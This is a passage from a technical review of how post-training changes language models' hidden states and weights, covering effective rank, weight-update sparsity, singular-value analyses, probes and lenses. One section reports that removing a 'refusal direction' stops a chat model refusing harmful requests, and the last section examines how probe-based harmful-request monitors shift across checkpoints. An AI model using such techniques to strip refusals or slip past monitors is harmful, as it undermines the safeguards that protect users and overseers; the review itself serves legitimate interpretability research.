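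SFT does not always expand the representations. *LoRi* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on chains of thought for programming cut the number of directions needed to hold 95% of the spectrum's energy from 293 to 85, while accuracy rose on three programming benchmarks. In contrast, *Layer by Layer* (2025) found higher entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in the ordinary Qwen 2.5. The Math model had extra mathematical pretraining and chain-of-thought fine-tuning.

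Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers put in the rows of the matrix. Zhao and colleagues, who track SFT layer by layer, measure the variety among tokens within one text separately from the variety among whole texts. Li and colleagues took one token per text, so they measured something close to variety among texts. *Layer by Layer* measured variety within a text, and *LoRi* pooled every layer and every token of the reasoning. A model's representations could easily become more varied within each solution while growing more alike across solutions to different problems.

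### Does compression explain what RL does?

Effective rank has been an unreliable indicator of ability. In image models, Garrido and colleagues found that a high effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise using it only to compare runs of the same training method. SFT and RL are different methods, so comparing them by effective rank goes beyond that advice. Across pretraining checkpoints of six language models, Li and colleagues found that effective rank correlated negatively with accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions (−0.62 to −0.89). Tülu's developers used some training stages that raised effective rank and one that lowered it, all to improve the same model.

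Li and colleagues also tested which directions OLMo-2-7B needs to answer SciQ questions. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut its accuracy from 97% to 16%, while removing only those ten left it at 97%. They conclude that the whole spectrum matters and that effective rank is a good summary of it. But the result can also be evidence against effective rank. In a spectrum with α = 1 and 4,096 directions, removing the top ten would nearly triple the effective rank, from about 430 to about 1,240. If OLMo's spectrum is similar, removing those directions changed its effective rank greatly with almost no effect on accuracy.

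Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group, prove a more general version of this point in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. Suppose a layer's states have equal variance in two directions, for an effective rank of 2. If the second direction shrinks to a third of its length, the variance shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank (using squares) falls to 1.4. The next layer can undo the change, as with the stretched vectors in the CKA example, so that the information and the output stay the same. With the right stretching and compensation, the spectrum can take almost any shape.

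Real transformers rescale their hidden states in ways that rule out most exact swaps of this kind, so the team also tested trained models. They gave three pairs of Qwen models, each a base model and its post-trained version, long streams of tokens from an artificial random process with hidden states of its own. An ideal observer would keep updating its beliefs about the process's current state, and probes can test whether the model's hidden states contain those beliefs. After post-training, effective rank was 12 to 19% lower in the later half of the network, while the probes' best fit to the beliefs (R², where 1 is perfect) changed by at most 0.05. Unlike the Tülu result, this shows where in the network the compression occurs, but the token streams are very different from mathematical reasoning and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

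A second experiment bears more directly on the loss of variety. Many RL recipes penalise a model for moving away from its starting probabilities, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. For any such β, the best possible model gives an answer the probability

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp( reward / β )

where p₀ is the starting model's probability. Two answers with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective protects that ratio.

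Li, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training two small Qwen base models with GRPO to choose among six letters. The letters were divided into three classes of two, and the reward depended only on the class. Without the penalty, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters grew ten to twenty times larger. A tenfold increase turns a 2-to-1 preference into one of about 1,000 to 1. With a strong penalty, the preferences returned to those of the base model within 1,000 steps. Effective rank fell in every run, with or without the penalty, so compression is a weak explanation for the narrowing of the model's choices. However, the models chose only single letters, so the experiment can't establish why Tülu solved fewer AMC problems at 256 attempts.

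Compression may matter more for later training. In small transformers, the team froze the network after post-training and trained a new linear readout for information that the reward did not depend on. The readout took longer to learn when that information had less variance left. After a two-hundredfold drop in variance, the readout did no better within its training budget than one on an untrained network, even though a probe could still recover most of the information (R² = 0.93). Developers could run into this problem if they follow RL with another training stage that needs information whose variance RL has reduced.

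### How concentrated the change itself is

Effective rank describes all the variation in a model's hidden states, most of which was there before post-training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) looked only at what SFT changed. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. The model has 26 layers, and Google had already trained it to follow instructions. For every token of held-out text, Chopra subtracted the old hidden state from the new one, then removed the average change. The squared singular values of the resulting matrix show how much of the remaining change lies along each direction. The table gives the share that lies along the largest direction.

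| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 79% | 33% |
| School mathematics | 68% | 17% |
| Calling software tools | 75% | 18% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89% | 20% |

At layer 7, most of the variation in the change lies along one line, but at layer 22 it is spread over many directions. Chopra takes this to mean that SFT makes broad, simple shifts early in the network and more detailed ones later. However, the residual stream carries the early shift forward, and by layer 22 fifteen more layers have responded to it, each in a way that depends on the token. A one-dimensional change would therefore probably spread out even if SFT had altered no weights above layer 7. The layer 7 figures could also depend on a few tokens with unusually large hidden states, since squaring gives these extra weight.

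Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the main direction represents. This separate network rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that tends to represent one concept. Google had trained the dictionary on the model as it was before Chopra fine-tuned it. At layer 22, between five and seven of the ten or eleven features closest to the main direction were unrelated to the task. In the mathematics model, seven were unrelated and only one concerned reasoning. The features at layer 7 were more mixed, and for two of the tasks, features for formatting and structure were as common as unrelated ones.

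This is a reason not to assume that the largest change teaches the task. The labels are rough, though, because a language model sorted the features using short written descriptions and was told to call a feature unrelated if it matched no assistant ability. Chopra also did not test whether removing the main direction lowered performance.

The dictionary also makes the change look much larger. At layer 22 of the sentence-pair model, the cosine similarity between old and new hidden states was 0.96, but between their feature strengths it was only 0.56. A feature switches on only above a threshold, so a small change in the hidden state can turn it on or off. In their small transformers, Li, Zheng and colleagues found that a probe fitted before RL could fail afterward because the information had moved to different directions, where a newly fitted probe could still recover it. A dictionary fixed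 before fine-tuning could likewise make concepts seem to have changed when only their directions had.

Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in acting mostly on early layers, because it disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis lists ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these totals mean only that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The safety model's hidden states also changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

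### Looking for leaked test problems

A benchmark score can also rise because the test problems were in the training data. This is hard to detect after RL, because the usual signs, such as an unusually high probability for the problem's text, come from training that directly raises the probability of given text. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for traces in the hidden states instead.

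They start with a suspect problem and generate several similar ones. They then blank out key information in each. At every layer, they average the hidden states over the text and subtract the average after blanking from the average before it. Call the resulting vector Δ₀ for the suspect problem and Δᵢ for the similar ones. They also paraphrase each blanked problem several times and measure the average distance R of the paraphrases from their centre. This gives three measures:

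shift magnitude = ( |Δ₀| − mean of |Δᵢ| ) / standard deviation of |Δᵢ|

directional collapse = cosine similarity between Δ₀ and the mean of Δᵢ

stability index = ( R₀ − mean of Rᵢ ) / standard deviation of Rᵢ

Directional collapse is high when blanking the suspect problem moves the hidden state in the same direction as blanking the others. Despite its name, it does not count dimensions. A higher stability index means more variation, so a memorized problem should have a low one. Gwak and colleagues expected a memorized problem's hidden state to change a lot when information is missing but barely when the problem is reworded, and on average this was true of the leaked problems. Their shift magnitude stood out most around layers 7 to 9, and their low variation stood out most in the early layers. The final score compares each of the three measures with its typical value for clean problems, reverses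 the sign of the stability index, and averages the results across all measures and layers.

For each of three RL-trained models, the team tested 30 problems from the model's own RL data (leaked) and 30 from AIME 2026 (clean). Each result below is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked problem scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | LaRA | Best of six methods based on outputs |
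|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Eurus-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero | 0.54 | 0.50 |

LaRA caught 46% of the leaked problems on LIMR, using a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of clean ones. On Olmo it caught 4%, which is no better than chance. With only 30 clean problems, 5% is one or two problems, so these rates are rough.

Gwak and colleagues then continued RL on data that included the 30 leaked problems. If the score tracks memorization, it should separate leaked from clean problems better as training goes on. For Eurus, AUC rose modestly, from 0.63 to 0.70 over two passes through the data. For LIMR, it fell from 0.80 to 0.72, then rose to 0.81. The leaked and clean problems came from different sources, so LaRA may partly be detecting differences in style or difficulty, although comparing each problem with similar ones should reduce this. If LaRA separated the two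 groups equally well in the models from before RL, memorization during RL could not explain the separation.

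## Where the weights change

When hidden states differ at layer 25, the cause may lie in any layer below it. Comparing weights avoids this problem, because subtracting layer 25's old weights from its new ones gives only the change that training made to that layer. This shows exactly where the weights changed, but not what the changes do.

SFT usually changes the weights near the output the most, whereas RL changes nearly every layer by a similar, very small amount. Neither pattern is a good guide to which layers the improvement depends on.

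### Measuring a weight change

Each layer of a typical model has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP. For one matrix, let ΔW be the new weights minus the old ones. Researchers usually measure its size by the Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or by the relative change ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, which Runwal and colleagues used. They also report the share of weights that changed, after choosing how far a weight must move to count as changed.

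Singular value decomposition shows which directions a change acts on. It splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the incoming vector along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the output along u. The singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest, and their squares add up to ‖ΔW‖². The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero.

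A change to only a few weights can still have a high rank. If we add 0.1 to the two diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, half the weights stay the same but ΔW has full rank. If we add 0.1 to all four entries instead, every weight changes but ΔW has rank 1, because its two rows are identical.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

Suppose one output of a matrix is a sum of 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1 or −1. If we move every weight up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically changes by about 0.06. If we instead move each weight up where its input is 1 and down where it is −1, the output changes by about 4.1, even though both updates change the same weights and have the same norm.

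*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures this effect in released models. For small weight changes, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities grows with the square of the change's size. Shiromani defines "leverage" as the divergence that a training stage causes, divided by the divergence from random weight changes of the same size.

| Stage | Relative weight change | Leverage |
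|---|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL applied directly to the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |

The values for DPO ranged from 378 to 22,570. When Shiromani kept the size of every weight's change but randomised the signs, the changes from RL on the base model became 350 to 1,200 times less effective. Most of the leverage therefore came from how the changes combined, as in the example above.

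RL's higher leverage only partly makes up for its smaller weight change. The change was about 150 times smaller than SFT's, which by itself would make the divergence over 20,000 times smaller, but its leverage was only about 130 times higher. The approximation is rough for a change as large as SFT's, but the result agrees with Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT alters next-token probabilities more than RL does.

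Some of the gap in leverage also comes from how far training moves the weights. In controlled runs on a 0.5B model, the leverage of both SFT and DPO fell as the weights moved further. At the same distance, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT.

### SFT moves the top layers most, but gains track the middle

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. They used ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and varied the amount of data and the training method to produce 1,070 models. At each layer, they correlated the size of the weight change with the model's overall gain in accuracy across a range of benchmarks.

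The weight changes grew towards the top layers, but they correlated most strongly with accuracy gains at a relative depth of about 0.6, or around layer 19 of a 32-layer model. The pattern of changes was also most similar across base models in the middle layers.

Harada and colleagues saw a change in the hidden states at the same depth. They estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. This number can be small even if the set curves through many directions. SFT hardly changed it in the lower half of the network, but from a relative depth of 0.6 it rose sharply and stayed higher all the way to the output. Where the rise starts is more informative than how long it lasts, because the residual stream would carry an expansion to later layers anyway.

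Harada and colleagues found that models whose middle layers changed more during SFT tended to improve more, and they suggest that these layers play a "pivotal role" in its benefits. But a correlation can miss a change that every model needs. Suppose every model had to change its last layer by the same amount to give answers in the right format. No model would improve without that change, but it would not correlate with the gains because it would be the same in every model.

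The link between changes in the middle layers and the gains could also be indirect. Datasets with text to which the base model already assigned high probability led to larger gains, and these datasets might also happen to change the middle layers more. Researchers have to intervene to find out which changes are necessary for the gains, for example by freezing layers or by applying RL to one layer at a time. Zhao and colleagues' block-swapping experiments, which also pointed to the middle layers, are stronger evidence because they are interventions.

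Still, the study is good evidence against judging a layer's importance by how much it changes. It is less informative about long reasoning, because the gains were averaged over tests that included general knowledge and instruction following.

### RL changes a little in every layer

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared released models before and after RL, which here includes preference methods such as DPO. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, counting any change of 0.00001 or less as none, while SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread across nearly every matrix of every layer in similar proportions. Only the small normalisation layers hardly changed. The changes also had almost full rank, on average over 99% of the maximum.

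The team then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an RL method called PRIME, but froze all the weights that had not changed the first time. In both repeats, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value from the first run. The repeated PRIME run produced a model that solved 72.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run. So the gain did not depend on changing the frozen weights. The team selected the remaining weights only because they had changed in the first run, so the result doesn't show that they form a reasoning circuit.

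The share of weights that change depends heavily on what counts as a change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the same threshold as Mukherjee and colleagues and found that RL had changed 23% of the weights of DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted any change in a weight's stored value and got 46% for the same model. *What Broke & Why* counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's weights, and found that RL had changed none of the weights in a 14B model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in every Qwen3-14B variant, RL included, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 32% for a Qwen3-14B model after RL.

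Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Training software usually keeps a precise copy of the weights but runs the model on a 16-bit version called bf16, which cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its bf16 value changes, which takes about 25 typical RL steps of about 0.000003 each in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but about 99% keep the same bf16 value. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

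Zhu and colleagues argue that RL does tend to change certain weights more than others, and that rounding only makes this visible. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, 55 to 60% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. When they rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's function, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance.

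Rounding could explain part of this too. The stored values of small weights change most easily, and all five runs began with the same small weights. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

The even spread of weight changes across layers is better established. Wu and colleagues found it in their 7B models, and *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports it for a 40-layer chess model, though the changes are slightly larger in the deepest third.

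### The map of reward gradients

The gradient shows how strongly the reward pushes on each layer during training, before updates are rounded or cancel out between steps. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) recorded it for every layer of a 28-layer Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters during GRPO training on school mathematics. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices sets how much each layer can learn.

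The largest average gradient in any layer was only 2.17 times the smallest. Layers 9 to 18 are 36% of the layers and accounted for 43% of the total gradient, so the concentration in the middle is slight. Sawant contrasts this with a report that the top 30% of layers account for over 80% of the gradient in SFT. That figure comes from another group's models and data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to RL.

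Sawant then gave the layers with larger gradients a higher rank, keeping the total the same. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 74.5% for equal ranks and 67.5% for ranks shuffled at random. Each setup had only one run and 200 test problems, so these differences could be noise. The effect on the gradients was much clearer, with a correlation of 0.97 between a layer's rank and its share of the gradient in the shuffled run. Layer 1's share, for example, went from 3.1% to 4.2% when its rank rose from 32 to 48. A gradient map therefore partly reflects how the researcher set up the training, not just what the task requires of each layer.

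### A full-rank change that works through one direction

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of RL's change to the weights is needed to match the trained model's accuracy. For every matrix, they kept only the first component of the change's singular value decomposition, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up to the norm of the full change, and added it to the base model. Across 13 models, the modified versions averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

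This and the finding of almost full rank can both be true, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. Suppose a change has one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.08. Its rank is 4,096, though the first direction is more than twelve times as strong as any other. That direction accounts for only 19% of the norm because there are so many others. Cai and colleagues measured almost the same share, 19.3%, in an RL-trained model. If the weaker directions are mostly noise, or act on inputs that rarely occur, removing them will have little effect on performance.

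"One direction" means one per matrix, so a 28-layer model with seven matrices per layer keeps 196. Besides deleting the rest of the change, the team strengthened each remaining direction about fivefold to restore the norm. Performance was best at about 0.7 times the full norm. Several other leading directions also recovered much of the gain when tested alone, which suggests that RL's change contains the same improvement more than once.

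The same test gave very different results for other kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model guides a student model on text the student writes.

| Training | Average norm of change | Share in first direction | Accuracy with first direction only, relative to full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
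| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| RL | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |

The results follow the size of the change exactly. A relative accuracy of 2.5% is almost certainly worse than the base model's own, so the SFT test probably damaged the model by forcing a very large change into one direction. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because relative accuracy was still only 47% when the team kept 90% of SFT's directions, which requires hardly any enlargement.

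Cai and colleagues also found that the first direction, u₁, evolves almost linearly during RL. They fitted a linear relation between u₁ and accuracy across checkpoints, with an average R² of 0.914. The fit tended to be best in MLP matrices in the middle and upper layers. However, u₁ has thousands of coordinates, far more than there are checkpoints, so this kind of fit can have a high R² even for random vectors.

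Their extrapolation test is more convincing. Using only checkpoints from the first 40% of training, they predicted the final weight change for three RL runs of Qwen3-8B. In the best case, applying the prediction raised average accuracy from 46.3% at the 40% mark to 53.3%, almost exactly what full training reached. In the other two runs, it closed about half and two thirds of the gap to full training. SFT and distillation showed no comparable linear pattern.

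The change also seems to act early in an answer. When the base model continued an answer from its first 20 tokens, written by the one-direction model, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model.

### Scaling and rotation

We can also decompose the full weight matrices before and after training and compare their singular values and vectors. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, did this for models that had gone through instruction tuning or distillation on long chains of thought. If the base model's matrix is UΣVᵀ, they describe the new one as approximately

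W(after) ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

The factor α is nearly the same for all the main singular values, both within and across layers, and Q rotates the input and output directions together. The attention output matrix, which adds attention's result to the residual stream, was an exception. Its singular values grew more than those of other matrices in every distilled reasoning model, but not in the instruction-tuned ones.

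He and Cao conclude that post-training reorients structures from pretraining rather than building new ones. The coordinated rotation is weak evidence for this, because small changes of almost any kind can produce it. For example, if a matrix has 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.02 to the top-right entry turns the output directions by 31 degrees and the input directions by 32. This happens whenever singular values are close together, as many are in a large matrix.

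Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely changed the singular values or the main directions, while SFT changed both noticeably more. This is partly because RL's overall change to the weights is small, and no singular value can move by more than the norm of that change. They also tested how much the main directions matter to RL by training only some of the weights. RL made the slowest progress when it could update only the half of the weights most important to those directions. Training the remaining weights plus the smallest ones, about 70% of the parameters in total, closely followed the course of full RL.

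### Six losses on the same solutions

SFT and RL usually differ in both their loss and their data, so either could explain why their weight changes differ. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each of six losses on solutions from one set. A stronger model had written these solutions for about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained LoRA matrices in the attention layers only. The table shows the cosine similarity between each method's weight change and SFT's, with two other runs for comparison.

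| Training | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Keeps only correct ones | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights them by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Scores each against others for the same problem | 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Pairs a preferred one with a rejected one | 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | Uses the model's own solutions instead | 0.03 |
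| SFT with another random seed | Same as SFT | 0.07–0.36 |

Discarding or down-weighting wrong solutions made almost no difference to the direction of the weight change. Offline GRPO differed from SFT most in the last five layers. Training the model on its own solutions instead of the stronger model's had a much larger effect than using GRPO's loss on fixed solutions.

The last row shows, however, that a low cosine alone does not mean two runs reached different solutions. Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed could produce almost perpendicular weight changes, mainly because LoRA's random starting values had made them respond to different input directions. When the team blended the two changes, the loss did not rise, so the runs had reached much the same solution. Wu and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular changes at every layer in separately trained RL models, but merging those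 models lowered their accuracy.

The comparison is also weak evidence about how models gain ability, because none of the methods clearly improved on the starting model's GSM8K score of 94.0%. SFT lowered the score to 87.6%, while DPO and online GRPO changed it by at most half a point. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and far fewer examples, and either difference could have affected the direction in which it changed the weights.

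Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the source of the text matters. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, as RL typically does, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Cai and colleagues likewise found that on-policy distillation changed the weights much less than ordinary distillation. RL's small weight changes therefore seem to result in large part from training on text that is already likely under the model, and not only from rewarding correct answers.

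## What can be read from each layer before and after training

To find out what information a layer holds, researchers train probes on its hidden states or apply the model's output step to them, because comparing weights does not reveal this. After post-training, they can usually still read the same facts from the same layers, often with the same probe. Post-training has a larger effect on how later layers use those facts.

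### Probes and their controls

A linear probe is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden states. For a hidden state h, the probability that the property is present is

p = σ(w · h + b)

Researchers fit the direction w and the offset b to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. A simpler version sets w to the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Both versions use only the position of h along w.

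A probe can score highly because of what it learned during fitting rather than what the model represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained a probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned a random part of speech to every distinct word and trained the same kind of probe on this control task, which it could learn only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

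A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accounting for the control can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next can have a similarly uninteresting cause.

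Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74% on random word labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although other tests suggested the opposite. The control works only if hidden states carry no information about the random labels. But each word always has the same label, so a hidden state that identifies the word also determines the label.

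A probe's control should account for any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

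Researchers also probe an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. Even a random network preserves a good deal of information about the words in its input, so probe accuracy is evidence of learning only if it is higher than on the untrained copy. For a study of post-training, the base model is the more useful comparison. If probes do as well on the base model as on the post-trained one, the information probably did not come from post-training.

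### Readable information may go unused

A probe can succeed even if no later layer uses the direction it reads. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), for example, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, as did simple classifiers based on word sequences, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34. Sensitivity here is the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of text, in units of the spread within one kind.

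Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several models used this information in their answers only after post-training.

In two models with checkpoints from each stage, the worsening on authorship happened during SFT. When Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, the results suggested that weights in the early layers were responsible. Copying hidden states between checkpoints showed that, from the middle of the network upward, the effect transferred through the tokens after the text, which contained the question and the cue for an answer, not through the text's own tokens. Comparing the checkpoints only on the text's tokens would miss this.

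*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied models that check claims posted by people with different jobs. Probes could identify the poster's job with nearly 100% accuracy in the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. But the effect of a high-status job on the model's verdict reversed at SFT, from leniency to suspicion.

RL can also change a model's output without visibly changing what probes can read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of RL on code. The model's recall of obligations from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of newly fitted probes showed no trend. In the same study, however, probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off.

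### The logit lens can miss an early answer

The logit lens needs no training, because it uses the model's own output step, a normalisation followed by the output matrix U:

scores = U · norm( h(l) )

The real output uses h(l) plus everything later layers add, so the logit lens in effect sets those additions to zero. The lens works badly if a later layer has to convert the answer into a form the output step can use, as in the addition study described earlier.

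Suppose the output matrix takes the score for "6" from the first coordinate and the score for "7" from the second. At layer 15, the model stores the answer in the third coordinate, as (0,0,3) for 6 and (0,0,−3) for 7. Layer 30 then copies it into the first two coordinates. A probe can read the answer perfectly from layer 15, but the logit lens gives 6 and 7 the same score until layer 30. If post-training moved the copying step to layer 20, the answer would appear in the logit lens ten layers earlier, although the model still computed it at layer 15.

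In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two of the models they tested, the logit lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half the layers. It was also biased towards certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model differed by 0.0068 bits.

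Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

scores = U · norm( A h(l) + b )

They trained A and b to match the final layer's predictions, which greatly reduced the bias. The translation learned on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, they found no significant difference between this lens and one trained on Vicuna. This suggests that fine-tuning left the relevant directions mostly in place. However, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, it may use early clues to predict an answer that the model has not yet computed.

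### Facts, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models in four respects, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. For each base model, they used the developer's instruction-tuned version and a separate version post-trained with SFT only.

**Facts.** The team paired true and false statements that differed only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The results map which layers and tokens influence the answer. The maps for base and post-trained Llama models correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. The Mistral results were similar, except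 in one case where the SFT model did the task very badly.

Some of this agreement is inevitable. Replacing a hidden state before the subject has no effect in any model, because the two statements are identical up to that point. Replacing the last token's state after the final layer always transfers the whole answer. The team also set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, and some locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more informative agreement is that information moved from the subject to later tokens at similar depths.

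Hidden states copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's way of representing these facts, but it also has representations that the base model can't use.

**Truthfulness.** The truthfulness direction is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. Du and colleagues fitted it on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. On post-trained models, a probe using the base model's direction did better than one using the model's own in 12 of 18 comparisons, and was never more than 2.3 percentage points worse. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction flipped post-trained models' answers about as well as using their own directions.

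**Refusal.** The team used the same method to calculate a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. They removed it from the hidden states to stop the model refusing harmful requests, and added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused.

| Direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
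|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect here, but it worked in other cases. Adding it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and removing it from a small Qwen model cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. The prompt format may also explain part of the difference, because the post-trained Llama models used their official chat formats while the base model used an improvised one, and the team took the direction from a different token in each.

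**Confidence.** Post-trained models often assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do. Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons cause this. These neurons hardly favour one token over another but can make the whole distribution sharper or flatter. The researchers identified ten in the last MLP of each model, and base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten of them. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But they identified the neurons from output weights, and the same neurons could still activate more or less strongly after post-training.

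### Using a monitor on the next checkpoint

Developers can use a probe as a monitor, for example to flag harmful requests, and would like to keep using it after they update the model. A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without controlling whether the model refuses, so the refusal result does not show that such a monitor would fail.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to a distilled and an instruction-tuned version of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A direction rotated by 30 degrees keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of its length along the old direction, so a probe can still separate the two groups well. In the distilled models,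 directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks the prompts. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, all the scores shift equally and AUC stays the same, but a fixed alarm threshold will flag a different share of prompts. Tsatsos also tested prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. With the threshold fixed, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of these on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. The probes' lead over a text-only classifier was also smaller on this second set, between 0.03 and 0.20 AUC. Some of the successful transfer may therefore come from alarming words in the prompts, which are the same for every checkpoint.

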